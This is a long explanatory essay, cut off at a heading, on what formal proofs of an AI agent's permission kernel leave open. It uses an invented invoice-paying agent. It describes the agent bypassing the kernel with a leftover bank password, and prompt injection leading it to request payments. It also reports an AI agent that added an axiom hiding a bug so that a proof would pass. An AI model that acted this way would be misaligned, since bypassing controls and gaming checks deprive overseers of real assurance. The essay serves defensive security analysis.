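# What formal proofs leave open in AI agent systems, and the evidence needed to fill the gap

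## The parts of an agent system and what a proof can say about them

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or making a payment, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Its core is a model, now usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot carry out these actions by itself. An *agent system* is the model together with the software, tools, permissions and people through which it acts.

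Developers can build such a system so that every action must pass through one small program, the *kernel*, which allows or refuses it. They can then write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the kernel must do, and formally prove that the kernel meets it. A *formal proof* is a machine-checked demonstration that a program, or a mathematical model of it, meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Such a proof is very strong evidence, but its scope is narrow, so anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with money needs to know what the proof leaves open and what other evidence could fill the gap.

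### How an agent acts

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent perceives its surroundings, plans, acts, reflects on the outcome and learns from it. Permission checks belong at the step where the agent acts.

When an agent processes an invoice for payment, ordinary software gives the model the invoice's text. The model responds with a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool ("pay") and fills in the payee, amount and reference. At this point there is only text. The surrounding software recognises the tool call and passes it to the kernel, which checks it against its rules and either forwards it to the bank or refuses it. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the loop starts again.

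Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, sells a checkpoint of this kind, a gateway between agents and their tools that blocks every tool call no rule permits. It became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a component an attacker can redirect should not enforce its own limits, and that a language model is such a component because it does not reliably tell instructions from data. A sentence hidden in a document can therefore redirect the model, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

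In the same post's example of a shop's discount rules, the customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. A checkpoint can reject a quantity outside the limits, but it cannot verify from the request alone that the quantity is accurate.

### The reference monitor

The idea behind the kernel is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on a practical problem: people with different security clearances had to share one computer, and one of them might be hostile. A wall around the machine is no help against somebody with a legitimate account. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the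 user may do. It set three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker simply changes it.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

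Anderson showed how a real system of the time failed these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 or 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyse. For comparison, Heiser (2026) puts seL4, an operating-system kernel well known for its formal proofs, at about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

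In an agent system, the model takes the place of the hostile user because it has legitimate access and nobody can say for certain how it will use it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the same requirements directly to agents. Its monitor runs as a separate process that the agent cannot modify, applies fixed layers of rules that people can test one at a time, and is the only connection between the model and its tools. That last property is *complete mediation*, which means that the agent can affect the world only through the kernel. It holds there because the system was installed with no other path to the tools. A proof about the kernel's code can show that the code follows its rules, but it cannot show that the rest of the system has no path around the kernel.

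### The invoice agent

One invented example will serve throughout. A company runs an agent that reads supplier invoices and orders about 200 payments a day, averaging £250, or roughly £50,000 a day in all. The company has a formal proof that the kernel never releases a payment unless

- the payee is on an approved list,
- the amount is at most £10,000, and
- the day's total, including this payment, is at most £100,000.

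Let *L* be the approved list and *S* the sum the kernel has released today. A request to pay amount *a* to payee *p* can pass only if *p* ∈ *L*, *a* ≤ 10,000 and *S* + *a* ≤ 100,000. After a release, *S* becomes *S* + *a*.

*AESP* (2026), a design for agents that spend money, has three ordinary rules: a cap on each transaction, a list of permitted addresses, and a rolling daily limit that also counts money reserved for pending payments. Unlike the other two rules, the daily limit requires the kernel to keep a record of what it has already released. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write their rules, by design has no operations that keep such a record, so a Cedar rule could check a daily total only if another program tracked the total and supplied it.

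The owner also wants fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 to be wrong. A payment is wrong if the company did not owe it, had already paid it, or owed a different amount. At 200 payments a day, that means an average of less than one wrong payment every five days.

### Proof compared with test

An engineer tests the kernel by sending it some requests and looking at what it does. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he made an exception in the same text for programs with a finite set of possible inputs, where trying them all amounts to a proof.

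Testing every case is possible in principle for the invoice kernel. Amounts in whole pence up to £10,000 give a million possible requests, and the running total can take about ten million different values. That makes about ten trillion combinations for a single payee, which would take nearly four months to test at a million tests a second. A sensible tester would instead try values at the edges, £10,000.00 and £10,000.01, and would probably catch most mistakes, but a proof covers every combination.

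In outline, the proof of the daily limit begins at the start of the day, when *S* is zero and therefore within the limit. Suppose *S* is within the limit when a request arrives. If the kernel refuses the request, *S* doesn't change. If the kernel releases the payment, it has first checked that the new total, *S* + *a*, is at most 100,000. Either way the total is still within the limit, so it stays there after any number of requests in any order.

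That argument does not depend on the model, and Moon and Varshney (2026) build their method on this in *Containment Verification*. They replace the model with a stand-in that may return any action of the permitted types, and prove that the software around it keeps to its policy for every such action. The result then holds whether the model is competent, confused or under an attacker's control, and it does not weaken when a more capable model is used. They contrast such *universal* guarantees with *empirical* ones, which cover only the inputs that somebody tried, and *distributional* ones, which cover a stated distribution of inputs. However, the list of permitted actions has to be narrow. If one of the agent's tools is "run any command on this computer", a proof that the agent uses only permitted tools guarantees very little.

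Software still needs testing after a proof. The engineers who built Cedar proved properties of a compact model of the language, then compared that model with the production code on millions of random inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the work on proofs exposed 4 bugs, including one that would have kept the program from ever finishing and that tests would have had difficulty finding. Random testing exposed 21 more. Ten of those were found by comparing the production code with the model, and the proofs alone would have missed them because they covered only the model.

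The company's proof shows that the kernel never releases a payment unless certain conditions are met. A kernel that refused every payment would also satisfy this property, so the proof doesn't show that the system can do useful work. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent rule language with a formally proved core, therefore treats safety and useful work as separate properties and checks each on its own.

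### Three payments

Moon and Varshney name three ways a verified system could still fail in use. The proof might fail, but the proof-checking software detects that. The other two failures can occur even if the proof succeeds. An effect may reach the world without passing the checkpoint, or the policy may not capture what its owner wanted. Three payments by the invoice agent show the difference.

**A payment to an unlisted payee.** An invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to send £3,000 to an unknown company. The model follows the instruction and writes the tool call, but the kernel refuses it because the company is not on the list of approved payees. The proof guarantees this refusal, however persuasive the hidden text is and however many attempts are made, provided that the running kernel is the one the proof covers and that the request has to go through it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*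 (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a malicious email asks a travel agent's software to send a passport to a stranger. The checkpoint blocks the request without detecting the attack, because the stranger is not an approved recipient. The proof does not show that the list itself is right, so the kernel will allow the payment if a clerk adds the fraudster to it.

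**A payment to a listed supplier for a forged invoice.** Now the invoice carries the name of a supplier on the list and asks for £4,000 for goods that nobody ordered. The payee is approved, the amount is under the cap and the payment fits within the daily limit. The kernel works exactly as the proof guarantees and releases the money, but the owner still counts the payment as wrong. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 proofs, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Whether the company owes £4,000 depends on orders and deliveries, which none of the kernel's three rules covers.

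Adding a rule, for instance that every payment must match a purchase order, would help, and companies should do it where they can. But the check then depends on the record of purchase orders, which somebody may have got wrong or tampered with. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an agent that may send a report only to an address from a designated directory. If an attacker has altered the directory, the monitor follows its rule correctly and the report goes to the wrong person. Some requirements also can't be turned into rules. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, points out that a monitor can often only estimate where a piece of data came from, and that the user's intentions can't be spelled out for it in advance. If the monitor can only allow or block actions, it will either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

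*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports measurements of a parallel case. An external monitor worked as designed, letting an agent delete no file outside its permitted scope in 1,350 trials. The monitor leaves deletions inside that scope to the agent, which made them in 31 of 42 trials designed to induce them.

The proof does show that forged invoices cannot draw more than £100,000 a day through the kernel, though ten payments of £10,000 would reach that limit. The limit is far too high to help with the owner's other target. If all 200 of a normal day's payments were wrong, at £250 each, the kernel would still release them because they would total only £50,000.

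**A payment that skips the kernel.** Before the company installed the kernel, a developer left a bank password in a file on the agent's server. The agent comes across it while trying to get round an error, writes a short script and pays £40,000 without going through the kernel. None of the three limits applies, and the £100,000 ceiling no longer holds. The proof is still correct because it covers only payments that the kernel releases.

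Suppliers' guarantees tend to state this limit. AWS, for example, promises in its documentation that its gateway checks every action that goes *through* the gateway. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which proves properties of a payment service for agents, lists complete mediation among its assumptions and names a second credential as the sort of route that a company must bring under control. It also shows why the kernel's own records cannot reveal a payment made by such a route. Two histories can contain identical reports even though one also includes a payment that bypassed the service, so any check confined to those reports must give both the same verdict. The company would have to check something else, such as the bank's statement, or the server before anything went wrong.

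Six other kinds of evidence bear on what the proof leaves open.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Question it answers about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source assurance | Records of where each part of the running system came from, who reviewed it, and whether anyone has altered it since | Is the kernel that runs today the one the proof covers? |
| Security review | Expert examination of design, code and configuration for weaknesses | Is there a route to the bank that skips the kernel? |
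| Behavioural evaluation | Runs of the agent on chosen tasks, with measurements of what it does | On a realistic set of invoices, does the agent order fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000? |
| Adversarial testing | Attempts by people or programs to make the system fail | Can a determined forger get the agent to pay a false invoice? |
| Outcome data | Records of what the system did in real use and what came of it | How many of the payments it has made turned out to be wrong? |
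| Third-party attestation | A signed statement by a body independent of developer and user that the system met stated requirements | Does anyone without a stake in the agent confirm the company's claims about it? |

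## Reading the proof: what was proved, about what, and on which assumptions

A supplier's claim that its kernel is "formally verified" means little until somebody has read the theorem. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) compares the assumptions behind a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy, which may exclude the disaster that happened. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

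The auditor can skip the proof itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. Their proof, which they wrote with the help of AI agents, runs to about 1.6 million lines. They did not inspect it, because a proof checker, a program that tests each step against the rules of logic, had already done so. But no checker can tell whether the theorem at the top is worth having. An audit therefore goes as follows:

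1. Restate the theorem in plain words, and say what each symbol stands for in the real system.
2. Write down the events the owner fears, and check that the specification forbids each of them.
3. Look for properties that hold only because they have nothing to apply to.
4. List the axioms and the trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold of the running system.
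5. For each assumption, name the other evidence that has to support it.

### The theorem in plain words

For a payment of amount *a* to payee *p*, the invoice kernel requires *p* ∈ *L*, *a* ≤ 10,000 and *S* + *a* ≤ 100,000. The protection this gives depends on whether *p* is a company's name or a bank account. If *L* holds names and the account number comes from the invoice, a forger can pass the payee check by printing a listed name above his own account number.

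The three conditions don't require *a* to be positive. Suppose *S* has reached 100,000 and the agent orders a payment of −£10,000 to a listed supplier. All three conditions hold, *S* falls to 90,000, and the agent can pay out another £10,000 although nobody has returned any money. The theorem is still true, since *S* never exceeded 100,000, but *S* no longer equals the total the company has paid. A programmer can prevent this by giving amounts a type that excludes negative numbers, and the auditor has to check that the code uses such a type.

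Moon and Varshney prove a general theorem of the same kind in *Containment Verification*. They describe one step of an agent system by the state *s* before the step, the action *a* that the model outputs, the event *e* that the surrounding software sends to the outside world, and the state *s′* after the step. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true of the steps the owner permits. For the invoice agent, *e* is either a payment order or nothing, and Π requires the three conditions to hold whenever *e* is a payment order.

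There are two descriptions of the software, a simple abstract one and a concrete one that follows the program's actual workings. The theorem has two premises:

- **Abstract safety.** In the abstract description, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions of the permitted types the model produces.
- **Refinement.** The two descriptions start in matching states. For every concrete step there is an abstract step with the same action, a matching event and a matching next state, and if the abstract step obeys its policy, the concrete step obeys its own.

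Every concrete step therefore obeys the policy. For any run of the concrete system, whatever actions the model took, refinement guarantees an abstract run that matches it step by step. Abstract safety holds for all abstract runs, so the matching run obeys the policy, and by refinement the concrete run does too.

The theorem so far is about a description of the system. A corollary extends it to the deployed system: if every outside effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the concrete description, then every outside effect obeys the policy. This condition is complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. They assume it holds, so a security review has to check whether it does.

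The three sources of failure they name correspond to different parts of the argument. A failed proof concerns the two premises. An effect that bypasses the software breaks the corollary's condition, but the theorem still holds. If the policy doesn't capture what the owner wanted, no premise fails, and the whole theorem can be true of the wrong Π.

They also say that their concrete description leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware. Concurrency matters a good deal for a kernel that keeps a running total. Suppose *S* is 95,000 and two requests for £4,000 arrive together. If the kernel checks both before it updates *S*, each check gives 99,000 and passes, and the company has paid out £103,000. A proof about a kernel that takes one request at a time rules this out only if the running kernel also takes one at a time.

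### Why the list of actions has to be narrow

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy allows an agent to read files only inside one folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps.

A policy of this sort can refer only to the kind of action and its arguments, because the checkpoint receives nothing else. When a payment tool takes a payee, an amount and a reference, those arguments determine nearly everything about the payment, so a condition on them works as well as a condition on the payment itself.

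A *shell* is a tool that runs any command the agent types. Its only argument is a text string, and what the string does depends on the programs and files on the computer. The command "python fix.py" might tidy a folder or empty a bank account. No procedure can determine what every program will do, so nobody can write "no payment above £10,000" as a condition on that string.

Some cases fall in between. For example, the reference on a payment is usually free text, so an agent could use it to send confidential data to a listed supplier. Requiring the reference to match the format of an invoice number would make that harder.

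### What the specification lets through

The company now writes down what it is afraid of and tries each event against the three conditions.

| Feared event | Does the specification forbid it? |
|---|---|
| £3,000 to a company not on the list | Yes |
| An eleventh payment of £10,000 in one day | Yes |
| £4,000 to a listed supplier for a forged invoice | No |
| A second payment of the same £250 invoice | No |
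| £8,000 to a listed supplier's name but a fraudster's account | Only if the list holds account numbers |
| A negative payment that makes room under the daily limit | Only if amounts cannot be negative |

Checking what was proved, about what, and on which assumptions takes an afternoon and needs no training in formal logic, but experts have missed gaps in what a proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of a service consistent across several computers. IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once, so a duplicated network packet could make one request count twice without contradicting the proof.

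For each "No", the owner can add a rule or look for other evidence. Checking invoice numbers against those already paid would stop an exact duplicate, but not the same bill under a new number. The company has to measure how the agent behaves when the number is new.

### Properties that hold emptily

The statement "Every payment over £1 million that this kernel released had two signatures" is true even if the kernel never released a payment that large. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true, and a proof checker accepts it without warning.

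Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs, and set three gates to catch worthless ones. The specification must be well formed, and the proof must fail both when its central argument is removed and when a language model plants a plausible modelling error in it. One specification passed all three gates although one of its safety properties was empty. Its properties referred to fields in a standard template, but the agent retrieved documents to answer questions and had effects that the template had no field for. A language model with access to the agent's code detected the mismatch and left the template's field blank. A property of the form "every entry in this record is permitted" then held because the record stayed empty, and nothing constrained the agent's real effects.

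The gates could not detect this because they test a different part of the proof. In runs where the language model wrote the property without seeing the code, it recorded the agent's effects in the template's fields under other names, and the property had something to constrain. Moon and Varshney made only four runs, on two agents, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often. They propose also checking that each property applies to at least one reachable case.

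Late in their project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich mistakenly believed they had proved that xv6's files stay consistent through a power failure. Their theorem assumed that after every power failure the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the failure had left it. One of their AI agents had recorded the problem in a long design document, which they had not read in full. They learned of it when they told an agent to file away the finished projects and it replied that this one was unfinished.

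The invoice kernel could have the same flaw. The proof of the daily limit assumes that *S* starts at zero. If the kernel crashes after releasing £90,000 and restarts with *S* at zero, it can release another £100,000 before midnight. The company would then have paid £190,000 in one day, even though each run satisfies the theorem.

Some simple checks catch much of this. The auditor can delete the £10,000 cap from a copy of the kernel and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the cap. The supplier should also be able to produce one run in which the kernel releases a payment and one in which it refuses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem specifies which outputs are legal, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. They point to a similar check, which is that anyone can start xv6 in an emulator, type a command and see the answer.

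### Axioms and the proof checker

An *axiom* is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Every proof rests on some, and a careless or dishonest author can add one that assumes the hard part of the proof. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to prove one xv6 function correct, it changed the function's code and added an axiom that hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The auditor should ask for such a list and a reason for each axiom.

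The list of axioms is only as reliable as the checker that prints it. The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Every number tried so far has reached 1, but nobody has proved that this always happens. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a *disproof*, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. According to the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean also reported that the disproof depended on no axioms.

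The disproof was false. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which Lean can prove any statement, including that any given payment kernel is safe. The fault was in Lean's *proof-checker kernel*, the part that finally decides whether a proof is valid. The developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attributes the fault to a missing check. In certain nested data type definitions, one argument was dropped before the proof-checker kernel had examined it. Lean's front end catches the error in ordinary use. Exploiting the fault requires a *metaprogram*, which can come in a downloaded library and is code that runs inside Lean while it processes a project and passes definitions directly to the proof-checker kernel.

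The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. According to Brossard's advisory of 2 August, no stable release contained it, but the release notes of Lean (2026) date the repaired version, 4.32.2, to 28 July. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* also lists versions before 4.32.2 as affected. The bug is listed in the US government's vulnerability database as CVE-2026-72844.

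Kumar's file also passed nanoda, a second checker written by a different programmer in a different language. It passed because Kumar used an older copy of nanoda with an unrelated bug, which the developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. So independent checking is still worth doing, provided both checkers are up to date.

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August (Lean, 2026), list five soundness faults, including the Collatz one. Two of the five could also mislead comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted people. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The trick relied on a low-level function that cuts up strings of text, and this time the proof-checker kernel was not at fault.

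How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof. Engineers working in good faith are unlikely to build a carefully malformed data type by accident, but an AI agent whose task is to get a proof accepted, or a supplier trying to win a contract, might build one deliberately. In those cases the company should check the proof again with current versions of two independent checkers, on a computer where hostile code can do no harm.

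### Where verified software has failed

seL4's engineers expect trouble elsewhere. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* they advise readers who worry about the proof to worry about its assumptions, because an error by the checker is much less likely. Studies of verified software mostly bear them out.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

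| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because the same researchers confirmed that mature unverified systems have many of them. The eleven bugs are typical of those that occur where verified code relies on assumptions about its environment. For example, Verdi's server assumed that one operating system call would return a client's whole request. When a request arrived in pieces, the server tried to interpret a fragment and crashed. Two of the tool bugs could let an incorrect program pass as verified.

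All 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, specification and scripts, a tiny part of the trusted base. This helps anyone with a limited testing budget, since a test kit aimed at these places detected 13 of the 16. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers did not look for bugs in the underlying operating systems or hardware.

A more recent experiment had the same result on a larger scale. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, so it alone gives no assurance about an archive that an attacker has made by hand.

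kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. After 105,823,818 runs it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside it. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's table of contents, about which nobody had proved anything. A file of 156 bytes could claim to hold several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

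The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, but its arithmetic wraps round at 2⁶⁴. When *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it reserves only 23 bytes, and the program then reads far more data into them. Such an overflow can let an attacker overwrite neighbouring memory. The runtime was part of the trusted base for lean-zip's proofs and for those of every other program verified and compiled with Lean.

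seL4 publishes its trusted base in unusual detail. On ARM processors the proofs leave out about 340 lines of assembly code, as well as about 1,200 lines that start the system. They depend on the processor working as its manual describes and on no other device writing directly into the operating-system kernel's memory. They also leave out *timing channels*, by which one program can infer another's secrets from how long things take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on closing these channels and making the result provable as work still under way.

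That last assumption affects only the proof that secrets do not leak, not the proof that programs cannot alter each other's data. An auditor should therefore ask which assumptions each theorem depends on. Timing channels matter to the invoice kernel's three limits only if an attacker could use one to steal the bank password.

Even a careful list of assumptions can be incomplete. In November 2012, seL4's researchers finished a proof that the system stops programs from passing information to one another. They warned that a processor might contain memory that the operating-system kernel never reads and so fails to clear, and that programs could use it to signal each other without contradicting the proof. Murray, one of the researchers, and van Oorschot recount that a colleague found such a channel within a month, on the same type of processor for which the team had verified seL4.

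### How much can a proof carry?

Some researchers want proofs to do far more than guard a payment tool. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that we can guarantee control of very capable AI systems only by building them to provably meet specified requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a checker that certifies that the AI meets the specification within that model. The best argument for this approach is that a system much cleverer than its testers may find a case they never tried, and a proof would cover that case if it lay within the model.

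Sceptics answer that a proof applies only to a symbolic model, and that nobody has an accurate model of the worst dangers. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what an unfamiliar virus does inside a human body over several years, and biology is nowhere near that. Even with perfect equations, someone would have to measure the body's initial state. DNA synthesisers and drones are sold today without proofs that they can do no harm, although such proofs would be worth a great deal of money.

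The reply to the sceptics is that they set the wrong task, because nobody needs to simulate a body to prove that a synthesiser's control software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes much of the sceptics' point.

The software can prove that a sequence is not on the list, but it cannot determine whether that sequence is dangerous. Similarly, the invoice kernel can prove that a payee is on a list, but not that the company owes £4,000.

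Still, proofs can now cover lower levels of a system than they used to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof, which took 102 days, covers start-up code, assembly code and devices that write directly to memory, all of which seL4 lists among its assumptions. Their proof still depends on an assumption about how the hardware behaves, which they took from the official mathematical description of the RISC-V processor, and they found a bug in that description. They also found that AI agents were effective at writing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to state them in. If that continues, AI will make proofs easy to write sooner than it makes it easy to know what to prove.

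For an agent that acts through a few narrow tools, the case for proof is strong, whichever side of the larger debate is right. Moon and Varshney claim no more than this. They exclude truthfulness and manipulation from the scope of their method and recommend combining it with others.

### What the invoice agent's proof assumes

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions into three kinds, which helps a company decide how to handle each. Some are conditions the company can enforce. For example, seL4's proof about information leaks holds only if the operator disables the usual way of delivering signals from devices. Others concern what an attacker can do, which the company can only test or estimate. The rest are supposed facts about the world, such as that memory keeps what a program writes to it.

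The invoice agent's list has all three kinds.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false | Evidence that must support it |
|---|---|---|
| The running kernel is the one the proof covers | None of the three limits need hold | Source assurance |
| Every payment goes through the kernel | The agent pays £40,000 with a leftover bank password | Security review |
| The kernel finishes one request before it starts the next | Two £4,000 payments take the day's total from £95,000 to £103,000 | Security review, with tests that send requests together |
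| *S* survives a restart and returns to zero only at midnight | A crash makes room for another £100,000 | Security review, with restart tests |
| Amounts cannot be negative | A negative order makes room under the daily limit | Security review of the specification and the code that reads requests |
| The list holds the right account numbers, and only authorised staff can change it | The kernel pays a fraudster | Security review and adversarial testing |
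| Each release leads to one payment of the same amount | The bank software resends an order after a delay, and the company pays twice while *S* counts once | Tests of the bank connection, and outcome data from bank statements |
| The operating system and hardware protect the kernel's memory | Another program changes *S* or the list | Security review, and third-party attestation for parts the company cannot examine |
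| The proof checker and the axioms are sound | The theorem itself may be false | A fresh check with current versions of two independent checkers |
| The three rules are enough for the owner's purpose | The kernel releases wrong payments to listed suppliers | Behavioural evaluation, adversarial testing and outcome data |

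## Source assurance: showing that what runs is what was reviewed and proved

The first assumption behind the invoice agent's proof is that the running kernel is the one the proof covers. A proof checker reads either the kernel's source code or a mathematical model of it. The company's server runs an executable file that a compiler made from some version of the source, together with libraries that other people wrote. *Source assurance* is the evidence that connects this executable to the source or model used in the proof. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for securing the software supply chain, starts from the observation that analysing source code is not enough, because somebody can change the code afterwards. Proving properties of the code is not enough for the same reason.

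Much of the evidence relies on two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A *digital signature* lets anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key signed that exact file.

### From a reviewed change to a running program

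The chain begins when a programmer proposes a change to the kernel. A second person should review the change, and the source repository should refuse it otherwise. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access made a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught it. Repositories identify each version of the source by a hash, so an auditor can check that the version the reviewers approved has the same hash as the version the proof checker accepted.

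The kernel also uses packages written by other people, called *dependencies*. A *lock file* lists the exact version and hash of each one, and the build fails if a package's contents have changed. This fixes which files the company uses, but does not show that they are harmless. If the newest version of a package is malicious when the company updates its lock file, the file will list that version and the build will accept it.

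A build service then compiles the source. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders took over the machines that did this and added malicious code during each build, where nobody reading the source could see it. The defence is an isolated build that also produces *provenance*, a record of which source, instructions and build service a file came from. Version 1.2 of the specification, which SLSA listed as current in June 2026, has three levels for builds above zero. SLSA's *Build* page defines them as follows:

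| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

SLSA version 1.2 also added levels for the source. Level 2 covers the history of changes, and Level 3 requires technical controls that continuously enforce the repository's own rules. SLSA is drafting another track for detecting tampering with the build environment. None of these levels measures the quality of the code or the honesty of its producer. A package's level doesn't cover its dependencies, so the company has to check each one separately.

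The company can check the build service's work by repeating the build. A build is *reproducible* if two people who compile the same source with the same tools get byte-for-byte identical files. Many programs need some work to become reproducible, because build tools tend to write the date or a folder name into the result. The work is worth the effort for a program as small as the kernel, because an attacker would then have to tamper with two unrelated build machines in the same way to avoid detection.

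The supplier signs the finished release, and the company's server checks the signature before installing it. Each time the kernel starts, the server should also hash the file and refuse to run it unless the hash matches the approved one. This check has to include the configuration, because if the kernel reads its £10,000 cap from a settings file, somebody can raise the cap to £1,000,000 without changing the executable's hash.

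### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that programs, including many agents, use to send requests to language models from different companies. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported more than 95 million downloads a month. Attackers published malicious versions twice in 2026, each time getting past a different link in the chain from reviewed source to running code.

On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its builds. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash, and that version had been published by attackers. The attackers then appear to have used stolen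 credentials to upload the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI.

Locking Trivy to a known version would have blocked that route. Users who required signed provenance from LiteLLM's build service would also have rejected the malicious packages, because that service had not built them. Customers who ran the official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run, were not affected because the image's dependencies were locked.

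The project then tightened its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the new measures included signed images and a rule that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish. Yet on 21 October the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of the attack. In May, a file containing a master key ended up in a public repository. The team noticed but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used it to get an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and, through that, two engineers' tokens. Days before the attack, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release as one engineer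 and approved it as the other. PyPI withdrew the package less than two hours later, after about 49,000 downloads, according to the security firm Wiz.

Two-person approval and the signature therefore both failed to stop the attack. However, the build had taken its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the container image's build records contained the false name. Comparing it with the expected name should have exposed the attack. An independent rebuild from the official source could also have exposed it, because that source contained no malware.

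Even a Level 3 build service would not have been enough by itself, because it would have accurately recorded the wrong repository and someone would still have had to notice the error. SLSA suggests that registries compare the recorded repository with the project's own and reject any package built from a different one.

The October malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and it collected passwords and cloud keys. If the invoice agent's server had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 while the bank password was still in a file there, the attacker could have made payments without sending any requests to the kernel.

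### The compiler

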